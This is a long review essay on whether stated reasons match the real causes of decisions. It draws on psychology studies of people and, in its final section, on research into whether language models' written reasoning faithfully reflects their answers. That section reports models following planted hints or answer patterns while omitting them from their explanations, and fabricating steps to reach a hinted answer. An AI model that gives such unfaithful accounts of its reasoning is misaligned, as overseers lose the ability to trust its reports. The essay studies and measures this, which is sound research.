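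Babic and colleagues share Langley's low opinion of rationalizations but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They criticize, among others, LIME, a program that explains other programs' decisions. In their example, a bank's complex model refuses Steve a loan. LIME then builds a much simpler formula that gives the same result for Steve, and presents its weights as the explanation. Another customer, Stacey, would get different weights, because each simple formula matches the complex model closely only for cases similar to the one it was built for. Babic and colleagues argue that such programs are supposed to give the reasons behind the model's decision but give, at most, normative reasons. When they discuss a patient waiting for a kidney, they doubt that the explanations provide even normative reasons, since nothing in the method tracks what matters morally.

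They would have people write a moral justification instead, often after the decision. They see no problem with that timing, because nobody would be presenting the justification as a history of the decision. Having to justify a decision still limits the decider's power, since it gives critics something definite to attack. They also recognise that an institution could use justifications merely to keep people quiet, and think a justification with no better purpose isn't worth having.

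Whether an argument's origin matters depends partly on how completely a reader can check the argument. Mathematicians often guess that a theorem is true before searching for a proof. This doesn't weaken the proof, because if every step is valid, no omitted fact can overturn it. In a moral argument, one omitted fact can change the conclusion, as Ben's 20% chance of survival without the bed might. The reader has to look for what the writer left out, and it helps to know that the writer was defending a choice already made. Babic and colleagues are therefore right that a good argument can come from a biased source, but a reviewer takes a risk by relying on that source to supply all the relevant facts.

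In the intensive-care case, Langley would want the record the system made while it was choosing. If the record showed that the system compared expected years of life, he would have to accept "because she stood to gain more years" as an explanation and reject "because she is more likely to survive", even if everyone at the hospital thought the second an excellent reason. Ben's family would learn what had counted against him, but the hospital would still have to show that expected years of life ought to count.

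Babic and colleagues could accept an argument from the hospital's ethics committee for counting years, even if the committee first considered the question after Ben's family complained. The argument would have to account for Ben's larger gain in the chance of survival and for any pattern in who loses out under the rule. They would not normally need the system's record, and if the argument failed, even a perfectly accurate record would not justify the decision.

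Before any particular patients need the bed, the hospital's committee could avoid part of the difficulty by asking one member to argue for counting years and another to argue against it. Neither would have a decision about Ana to defend, which is one of the conditions under which Haidt thinks reasoning may work objectively. Each would also face the kind of critic that Mercier and Sperber recommend. Members might still have strong intuitions about age, but an argument that exposed a bad intuition could change who gets the bed.

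## Whether people's stated reasons report what moved them

A doctor on the hospital's committee may say that she voted for Ana because of the years Ana stood to gain, and she may be right. But checking her answer requires evidence besides her word. Researchers get this evidence in two main ways. They can change one feature of a situation for some people but not others and see whether the choices shift, or they can collect many choices from one person and calculate which features best predict those choices. They then compare the result with the reasons people give.

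### Influences that people leave out

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and explained their choice. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone said no when asked whether it might have affected them. The experimenters found the position effect by accident while trying to manipulate the garments' smell. It also appeared among 378 people who compared four different nightgowns.

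In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered quick questions, such as naming a detergent. Memorising a pair like "ocean" and "moon" made people more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the expected answers rose from 10% to 20% of responses. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers, and said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But these reports didn't match the actual effects. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of people who reported one was more than double the experimenters' estimate of how many had been influenced.

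People also said they were influenced by things that had no measurable effect on them. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions described the baby's messy crib, and 86% of the students who read that description said it had increased the passage's emotional impact. Students who read the passage without it reported being just as moved.

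Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people report what influenced them, they judge what would be a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. Five details differed between versions of the file, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated four of her qualities and then reported how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other people, who hadn't read the file, guessed what the influences would be.

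The women's reports about the applicant's intelligence correlated with the actual effects of the details at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation. The outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. The women's reports correlated at −0.31 for how much they liked her, and at only 0.14 for her sympathy and 0.11 for her flexibility. The outsiders did about as badly on these judgments and made similar mistakes.

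Judges have far more practice at explaining their decisions than shoppers do. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment in which 32 US federal judges each had 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case before an international tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn varied a weak precedent and, separately, some legally irrelevant characteristics that made one defendant more sympathetic than the other. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more.

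The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the ruling under appeal differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Anyone who relied on those reasons would have been almost completely wrong about what had moved the judges.

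However, the study included only 32 judges. If the two groups were equal in size, a gap of 45 percentage points would be about seven judges out of sixteen. The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate effect of precedent, especially since the precedent was weak by design. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) registered their plans in advance and then gave 61 federal judges a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

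The effect may also depend on who is deciding. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite law schools. The judges' decisions followed sympathy rather than the law, and the reverse was true of the students' decisions. An opinion that cited only legal considerations would therefore have described the students' decisions more accurately than the judges'. The judges' half used the same design as the 2016 experiment and almost the same number of people, so it should not be counted as independent confirmation of that experiment.

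Even if sympathy did sway the judges in 2016, some of them may have known it. Judges aren't supposed to decide appeals by how much they like the defendant, so a judge who noticed her sympathy would have had good reason to leave it out of her opinion. The experiment also compared groups, so it can't show which judges would have decided differently with the other defendant, and therefore which opinions left out something that affected the ruling.

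### Causes and considerations

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. Critics mainly object that someone can fail to name a cause of her choice and still know how she made it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-examination of the stocking study, argues that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself, and so asked people about the wrong thing.

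Suppose a shopper felt the stockings from left to right, thought the last pair was the softest, and chose it for that reason. Its position may have made it seem softer, but "It felt softer" would still be a correct report of the consideration she acted on. The stockings were identical, so her belief was false, but a false belief can be an operative reason, as Othello's was.

If this defence is right, the shopper describes her own deliberation more accurately than it first appeared, but her answer isn't much more useful. If the interviewer rearranged the stockings, she might well pick a different pair and find that one softer. Similarly, a doctor who reads Ana's file last and is most impressed by it may sincerely cite Ana's additional years. The hospital would still want to know that reversing the order of the files could have changed the doctor's vote.

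Nisbett and Wilson recognised some of the weaknesses in their evidence. The influence they manipulated was often only one of several causes, so people could have been right that something else mattered more. Some people may have denied the position effect because they didn't want to look foolish. Nisbett and Wilson had also chosen many of their cases because they expected people to be wrong about them, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. The studies therefore show that people can make such mistakes, but not how often they do so in ordinary life.

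Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review of earlier research selective and argued that the new data were undermined by demand characteristics, the cues that lead people to say what they think an experimenter wants. They also objected to the inference that participants lacked access to their own thinking because their answers resembled those of outsiders. A driver who says she stopped because the light was changing will agree with any bystander, but that doesn't mean she had to guess. Agreement is stronger evidence of a lack of access when participants and outsiders make the same mistake, as they did with the ratings of how likeable the job applicant was.

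Each woman read only one version of the file, so Nisbett and Bellows could compare the women's reports only with average effects. Even if the coffee lowered the average rating, a woman who said it had made no difference to her could have been right. To check individual reports, they would have needed many judgments from each woman.

### Defending an answer one did not give

Another way to test an explanation is to ask people to justify a choice they never made. In the first experiment of this kind, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, an experimenter asked people which of two women's faces they found more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why. On three of fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists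 call choice blindness. Some then explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran a similar experiment on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues in Sweden, such as state surveillance of e-mail. By the time they turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper had come off it and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

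69% of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals. The researchers counted a reversal as noticed if the person corrected it, showed any surprise, or later claimed in an interview to have felt that something was wrong. Even by this generous standard, people noticed only 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged which side each person's explanation supported. For 53% of participants, all three agreed that the person had argued at least once for the opposite of their original view.

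People missed reversals even when they had expressed an opinion. The researchers left out neutral answers, and the missed reversals moved people's answers by an average of 4.4 points. People missed almost a third of the reversals of their most extreme answers, and those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than others. But politically active people noticed more reversals of their answers on current issues than on general principles, so familiarity with a subject may help people notice.

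The procedure may have encouraged people to go along with the altered answer. After each person read a reversed statement aloud, the experimenter summed it up with a question beginning "so you do agree" or "so you don't agree", and contradicting this summary may have felt awkward. Hall and colleagues reply that they had told participants nobody would judge or dispute their opinions, and that anyone could easily have said they had misread a question. Many of those who noticed the change did say they had misread.

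If someone opposes surveillance and argues for it a few minutes later, that argument can't be what led them to oppose it. So people can evidently produce a coherent moral argument that played no part in their original answer. The explanations they gave for unaltered answers may still have been accurate, because people who can make up a reason may also remember a real one.

The result supports Haidt's view that people often construct reasons after they have made a judgment, but it is harder to reconcile with his view that quick feelings produce those judgments. Hall and colleagues point out that people with strong feelings about surveillance should have felt that something was wrong when they found themselves endorsing the opposite view.

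### Explaining a difference between two cases

Lipton's test requires a difference between cases that was also a cause, but real cases usually differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference mattered. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, avoided this problem by writing pairs of dilemmas that differed in a single feature. If people judged the two dilemmas differently, that feature was the likely cause, and the researchers could check whether people mentioned it in their explanations.

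In one set of dilemmas, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and the body of a man on a footbridge would slow it down. Frank pushes the man off. Evan pulls a lever that drops the man onto the track. Jeff declines to pull a lever that would stop the man from falling. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops the man in its way. In each case the man dies and the five survive.

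On a website, 332 people rated such acts and omissions on a scale from forbidden to obligatory. Average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. The researchers then showed each person, side by side, up to five pairs that he or she had judged in line with a principle, and asked for a justification of the difference in judgment. They counted an answer as adequate if it named a factual difference that could account for the person's two judgments, even if it wasn't the one the researchers had in mind.

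| Principle | Example | Adequate | Unsure how to justify it | Denied a moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by action is worse than harm by omission | Evan and Jeff | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it | Frank and Evan | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | Evan and Dennis | 32% | 22% | 17% |

Most people could state the principle about action, but fewer than a third of the justifications adequately explained the difference between using someone's death and merely foreseeing it, a distinction central to the doctrine of double effect. People's judgments still followed that distinction fairly reliably. Some people gave a principle that didn't fit their own answers, claimed to have pressed the wrong button, or assumed facts that the story ruled out.

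People could usually identify physical contact as the feature that distinguished the cases, but they were less willing to defend it. One participant admitted being "fooled" because pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man. By comparing the cases, the participant had apparently discovered a reason that had influenced their judgment but that they didn't consider a good one. A doctor who discovered that she gave more weight to patients she had examined in person might react the same way.

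This test required less of people than the interviews about moral dumbfounding did. To pass, they only had to say that they had responded to the difference between harmful actions and harmful omissions, without explaining why the actions are worse. Few could identify the difference between harm used as a means and harm caused as a side effect, and that failure is hard to blame on an interviewer who rejected their reasons.

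Success is harder to interpret, because people had both texts in front of them and could have worked out the principle only when asked to justify their answers. Cushman and colleagues accept this, and say that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at establishing it. One of the researchers also did much of the coding. Four of the six pairs about means and side effects produced average differences of 0.3 points or less on a seven-point scale, and someone who gave two slightly different ratings through inattention would have had no principle to report. But the principles still differed when the researchers allowed for the size of these gaps.

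Cushman and Young (2011) later found evidence that both the action principle and the means principle affect moral judgment through representations that aren't specifically moral. That could make a principle hard to state, because people may experience only its result. But it doesn't explain why people found one principle so much easier to state than the other.

### Reporting one's own priorities

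Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured what mattered to each person separately. In their main experiments, people chose between homes to rent, each described in a table of nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The standard model of such a choice assumes that a person gives each attribute a weight *w*, multiplies it by the home's score *x* on that attribute, and adds up the results:

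V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉.

A simpler case with two attributes shows why one choice isn't enough to identify a person's weights. Home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.3 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. A person who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20 values A at 0.66 and B at about 0.56, so she chooses A. Anyone who weighted size more than twice as heavily as the kitchen would make the same choice. Each further choice can rule out some of the remaining weights, and the researchers collected 100 choices from every participant.

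They also allowed for shortcuts, such as basing a choice on a single attribute or counting every relevant attribute equally. Earlier researchers had often assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum, but it best fitted the choices of only 40% of these participants. Applying that formula to the other 60% could have made accurate reports look inaccurate.

After making their choices, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. For each person, the researchers correlated the reported weights with those that best fitted the choices. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 in one with films, where participants had to watch the trailer of one of the films they chose. Each experiment had about 240 usable participants. A person who understated every weight by half would still get a perfect correlation, so the researchers also measured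 the average gap between reported and fitted weights. It was between 0.12 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1.

About half of the participants in the experiments with homes relied on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect score just by naming it. Excluding them lowered the average scores only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate when describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

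Researchers who study decisions had expected much less self-knowledge. When Morris and colleagues described the experiment with homes to 147 of them, their average prediction for the correlation was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that an accurate report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. Morris and colleagues ran a demanding version of this test, in which they showed each outsider all the choices one participant had made and paid outsiders more for more accurate answers. The participants' own reports were still more accurate, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

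A sceptic can reply that participants inferred their reasons from private knowledge of their own tastes. Someone who already knows that she hates small homes can report that size mattered to her without observing how she decided. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate, but they don't claim to have ruled it out. It would hardly matter to Ben's family whether a doctor knew her priorities by introspection or inference, as long as she described them correctly.

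Accuracy varied widely between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the tests and questionnaires the researchers tried predicted it, including one about people's insight into themselves. The hospital therefore couldn't identify the doctors who explain their decisions most accurately by asking how well they understand themselves.

### Why the results differ

People may know a lot about the influences that Morris and colleagues asked about but very little about the kind that Nisbett and Wilson planted. The size of a home was an obvious reason to prefer it, whereas the position of a pair of stockings, though also visible, looked like an accident of the display. Someone could correctly report that size mattered three times as much to her as the kitchen, yet have no idea that she tended to favour whichever home appeared on the right. Morris and colleagues randomised the positions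 of the homes and didn't ask about them. They suggest that a future experiment could add subtle visual cues that alter people's choices and test whether people can report the change.

People can misjudge how something affected them even when they noticed it. The women who rated the job applicant had read about the spilled coffee, but still misjudged how such details affected their liking for her. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about what influenced them when the real influence is noticeable and plausible, and there are few other plausible causes. They thought admissions officers and mechanics would describe their own judgments fairly accurately, because people in these jobs learn explicit rules about what to look for and get feedback on whether they follow them.

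The example of the judges suggests a limit to this. Legal training teaches judges which considerations ought to decide a case, so they can always cite plausible reasons. Those reasons are accurate if the judges follow their training, as the law students in the comparison seem to have done, but a judge swayed by sympathy can cite the same precedents. Likewise, doctors who learn a rule for allocating beds can recite it whether or not they applied it to Ana and Ben.

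When a person makes many choices, the researcher can better estimate what those choices depend on, and the person has more opportunity to notice a pattern. The outsiders in the experiment with homes reached an average correlation of about 0.63 from the choices alone, so a pattern of choices can reveal a lot. The shoppers chose one pair of stockings and the judges decided one appeal, so they had little to learn from.

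The form of the question also affects what people report. Someone who explains a decision freely has to think of an influence, consider it worth mentioning and be willing to admit it. The judges' silence about the defendant could have come from a failure at any of these steps. People who rate a list of attributes don't have to think of the attributes themselves. Their answers are also easier to check, since "survival and age both mattered" could be true of almost any doctor, whereas weights of 0.7 and 0.2 could turn out to be wrong. But asking for numbers isn't enough to make people accurate. The women who rated the job applicant also reported influences on numerical scales, and some students who were asked directly about word pairs reported effects that probably hadn't occurred.

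No experiment has varied all three conditions separately, so how much each contributes is unknown. Morris and colleagues also made self-knowledge easier in other ways. They told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, made them wait seven seconds before each choice, and presented everything in a neat table. They warn that people may be less accurate about choices that involve others, where they have a motive to overlook or hide their biases.

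The hospital could borrow from both kinds of experiment. It could show each doctor a hundred invented pairs of patients, estimate how much weight she gave to age, survival and the gain from the bed, and compare this with what she reported. Without telling her, it could also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as which file came first or how sympathetic a patient's family seemed. Her own account would be useful evidence about the medical figures, but her choices would be better evidence of whether the other details had swayed her. The hospital should also ask for her reasons promptly. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped as time passed, because people forget what was in front of them and fall back on the usual explanation for such a decision. If Ben's family waits months for an answer, the doctor may give them the usual reasons for choosing a patient like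 Ana instead of the reasons that moved her.

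## Whether a language model's written reasoning produces its answer

If the hospital's system is a language model, it can supply a text of its reasoning written before the verdict, which no doctor can. The hospital can delete a sentence from this text, let the system continue, and see whether Ben gets the bed instead. Many researchers assume that a model's reasoning trace produces its answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument works only if the trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer. The same is true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

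### Three conditions

Barez and colleagues think a trace must meet three main conditions to count as a faithful explanation. One is that its steps must causally affect the answer. Suppose the trace contains the sentence "Ana is more likely to survive than Ben", and someone changes "more" to "less" and lets the system finish. If the system still chooses Ana, the sentence seems to have made no difference to the choice.

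The conclusion must also depend on the reasoning, not on something the reasoning leaves out. Barez and colleagues return to the triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and add a note to the question that wrongly states that the sides add up to 32 cm. A model may work through the same steps as before, correctly until the last one, then take 32 from the note as its answer without mentioning the note.

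Finally, the trace must include every important cause, so one that discusses only survival fails if age also influenced the choice.

### Planting a cue

The simplest test is to plant a cue in the question and see whether the model's explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. In one version, according to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct answer in a prompt was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led them to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations supported whichever answer they had chosen and didn't mention the pattern.

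This method gives researchers a known cause, which they usually lack. They ask the same question with and without the cue. If the model switches to the answer the cue suggests, the cue probably caused the switch, so a complete trace would mention it.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to write out long reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A model can also invent steps to fit a hint, much as Yudkowsky's clever arguer writes arguments for a conclusion already chosen. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a calculation that reached 4, but an analysis of its internals indicated that it had started from 4 and worked backwards to find an intermediate value of 0.8.

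In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger version of the test on 12 models with published weights. He asked 498 multiple-choice questions and added cues that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases involving a written cue. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the trace relied on the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly.

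Young also searched each trace for telltale words and asked three other models about the traces that had none. This second method gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The two methods' rates differed much more for some cues than they did overall.

| Cue | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
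| Data attached to the question include an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The figures for the professor suggest why. Nearly every trace seems to have mentioned him, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half as relying on what he believed. Similarly, the hospital's system could write "The consultant favours Ana, but I should decide on the medical facts" and then choose Ana because the consultant favours her. Ben's family would learn the consultant's opinion, but not that the system had relied on it.

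Differences like this make it hard to compare studies. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. He suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed since their study, and that his judge used a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgment. Whether the cue points to the right answer may matter too. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that is typical, tests with misleading cues overstate how complete traces are when the cue is correct.

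People who read only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the cue in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress what they have recognised. That may be too strong, since an answer can omit the cue just because it is short. Still, a hospital that gave Ben's family only the answer would often be withholding the more informative text.

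A cue test can show that a trace is incomplete but not that it is complete. A model that always mentions the professor may still leave out an influence that nobody tested, such as the patients' ages. Young asked each question only once with each cue, so some models may have switched to the suggested answer for another reason, in which case a trace that didn't mention the cue was accurate.

### Changing the trace

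Researchers can also change the trace, rather than the question, and see whether the answer changes. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, added mistakes to them or reworded them, and then had Claude models answer. According to Young, how much the answer depended on the trace varied greatly from task to task. Barez and colleagues cite this work as evidence that traces can become less faithful as models get larger.

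The hospital could run this test by changing "Ana has an 80% chance" to "Ana has a 55% chance" in the trace, while leaving her file alone. If the system then chose Ben, the figure in the trace would have affected its choice. If it still chose Ana, the result would be harder to interpret, because the system might have ignored the trace, or it might have corrected the figure from her file, which still had 80%, without comment. Barez and colleagues give an example of such a correction, in which a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 cm and then uses the right figure, 13 cm, to work out the perimeter.

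A model can also reach the same answer by several routes at once. Asked for the square root of 144, it may use the memorised fact that 12 × 12 is 144, match the question to similar problems, and calculate the root. If someone deletes the multiplication from the written reasoning, the model will still answer 12 because the other routes produce it. That doesn't prove the multiplication played no part when it was there. A system that uses age to break ties can mislead a tester in a similar way, because changing the age has no effect when there is no tie.

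A changed answer can also mislead. The model might never write the edited trace itself, so it may respond unpredictably for reasons unrelated to the edited step. A trace might also help a model whatever its content, because writing more text gives the model more computation before it answers. In some studies, adding meaningless dots helped models solve problems they had previously failed. Models trained on corrupted traces have also performed about as well as models trained on correct ones. Cutting a trace could therefore change a decision by reducing computation, even if the content of the deleted sentences was irrelevant. Replacing those sentences with filler of the same length would help show whether the lost content or the lost computation changed the decision.

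### Following the information

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, wanted a test that works without a planted cue. They ask how much of the information that determines the answer (A) passes through the reasoning trace (C) and how much goes directly from the prompt (P) to the answer. They set out three requirements.

The trace should be sufficient, meaning that someone who reads only the trace can tell what the answer will be. Jia and colleagues measure this by the entropy H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace. If a reader of the hospital system's trace is 95% sure the system will choose Ana, the entropy is about 0.29 bits. If the reader learns from the trace only that both patients have strong claims, and so gives each a 50% chance, the entropy is 1 bit.

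It should also be complete, so that the prompt adds almost nothing to what the trace already contains about the answer. In symbols, the mutual information I(P; A | C) should be close to zero. To estimate this, Jia and colleagues stop the model from looking back at the prompt while it writes its answer, and compare the new probabilities with the usual ones. Suppose the hospital's system normally chooses Ana with 90% probability, but with only 60% when it can see nothing except the trace. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, is

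0.9 log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.6) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.33 bits.

The value would be zero if blocking the prompt made no difference. A positive value means something in the patients' files reached the answer without passing through the trace. That could be age, which would be a serious omission, or it could be the survival figures, if the trace mentions them only vaguely and the system checks them again before answering.

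Third, the trace should be necessary, so that changing it would change the answer. Jia and colleagues estimate this by blocking the model's access to the trace instead of the prompt. They also use gradients, which indicate how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each part of the text, to calculate what share of that sensitivity comes from the trace.

Jia and colleagues checked these measures on two models, using hard science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Other language models judged that the first model had acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and the second in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also rated the first model as more faithful, but blocking the trace rated the second higher. Blocking the prompt gave erratic results when a model was almost certain of its answer. The researchers therefore rely mainly on gradients. Their check is encouraging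 but weak, because a useless measure would put two models in the right order half the time.

Their measures treat the trace as a whole. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ask which of its steps mattered. At each step they had the model finish the trace 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then compared the results before and after the step. They call the difference the step's advantage:

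advantage = chance of the original answer after the step − chance before it.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again. This didn't change its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote, in almost the same words, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This time the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, because the model had found a sign error.

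Steps like the second are rare. For the smallest model, with its long-reasoning mode switched off, fewer than 2% of steps in the main test set changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues then asked other language models to find the important steps by reading the traces. Even the best did very badly, though better than chance. Models trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, where noise in the data limited a perfect judge to about 0.6. They scored at most 0.10 on traces that ended in a right answer, where a perfect judge could have scored more than 0.5. So a hospital manager who picks out the sentence in a trace that seems to have decided the matter will often pick the wrong one.

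However, a step with no advantage may still be necessary. If a model always works out that 0.8 is more than 0.6 before it chooses Ana, writing that down won't change its chance of choosing her, because the model was going to write it anyway, but deleting the step might still change the choice. Du and colleagues recognise this and present their measure as an addition to tests that alter the trace. They studied small models, mostly on mathematics, so their percentages may not apply to the larger models a hospital would use.

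### Traces before a moral verdict

Du and colleagues ran one test on moral judgments. They gave a small model 100 stories whose authors had behaved badly, according to a strong consensus of online readers, and added a cue suggesting that the author was not in the wrong. The model judged the author not in the wrong 37% of the time without the cue and 95% of the time with it. The proportion of reasoning traces with at least one step that clearly changed the likely verdict fell from 58% to 15%.

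The cue therefore seems to have determined most of the verdicts before the model had written anything. A trace could mention the cue, and so pass the first kind of test, even if none of its steps affected the verdict. But more than half of the traces written without the cue contained a step that did affect the verdict, which is evidence that models' moral reasoning sometimes influences their answers.

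Researchers can also compare reasoning that comes before a decision with an explanation that comes after it. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, using 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. One prompt told the model to reason step by step before deciding, and another told it to decide first and then give its reasoning. A model judge sorted the reasons into 16 types, such as saving the most lives or protecting the vulnerable. Each type counted as either consequentialist or deontological (based on duties, rights or fairness).

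Samway and colleagues subtract the deontological share of the reasons from the consequentialist share. The average difference was 0.052 for reasoning written before the decision and 0.230 for explanations written after it. If the two shares add up to one, about 53% of the reasons were consequentialist before the decision and 62% after it. On these averages, reasoning before the decision was almost evenly balanced, although Samway and colleagues write in their summary that it favours deontological principles. Such reasoning was mainly deontological only in some kinds of dilemma, such as those where the groups differed in gender.

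The decisions also changed. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), models scored 0.792 when they reasoned first and 0.641 when they decided first. Deciding first therefore led models to give more reasons about consequences but save fewer people. Samway and colleagues suggest that without prior reasoning, the models may rely on associations with features such as age or status and then justify the choice by its consequences.

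They also found that the reasons models gave before deciding were more closely correlated with how often the models saved the larger group than the reasons given afterwards. They think this makes the earlier reasoning more faithful, though they accept that a correlation can't show that the reasoning caused the decisions. The two prompts also produced different decisions, so the earlier and later reasons didn't explain the same choices. To find out whether a model gives different reasons after deciding, someone would have to take a decision it had reached by reasoning, ask it for a justification, and compare the two texts.

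Models also shift between ethical theories within a single trace. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* divides moral reasoning into four steps and uses another model to divide 100 points among five ethical theories at each step, including utilitarianism and Scanlon's contractualism. Across three models, the theory with the most points changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time. The same theory led throughout in 16% to 18% of traces.

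The switching is probably less chaotic than it sounds. The leading theory at a step typically had only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small change in emphasis could count as a switch. All three models leaned towards utilitarianism at the third step, possibly because they had to consider several perspectives there, which may have led them to weigh harms and benefits. People who rated the traces for coherence gave almost identical average scores to traces that switched often and traces that didn't. A doctor deciding between Ana and Ben might also think about fairness first and the number of survivors afterwards, and her decision could depend on both.

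Switching between theories might still indicate how firmly a model holds its verdict. The researchers took 20 traces that kept to one theory and 20 that switched, and tried three times to talk the model out of each verdict. The model reported changing its judgment in 68% of attempts when the trace was consistent and 88% when it wasn't. With so few traces, and three attempts on each, this is only suggestive. The researchers could also estimate the mix of theories from the internal activity of two models. But when they altered that activity to influence the mix, the link between consistency and accuracy grew stronger in one model and disappeared in the other, so they haven't established how the theories contribute to a verdict.

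In a trace, the model sometimes appears to reconsider, for example by checking its conclusion against the facts or trying another interpretation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) examines 9,831 traces from three reasoning models judging personal conflicts that people had posted on Reddit, and reports some re-checking in 45.8% of them. The researchers asked for each verdict in three formats, which differed in how they gave the instructions and whether the explanation came first. When a model re-checked its reasoning in all three, its verdicts agreed across the formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never re-checked.

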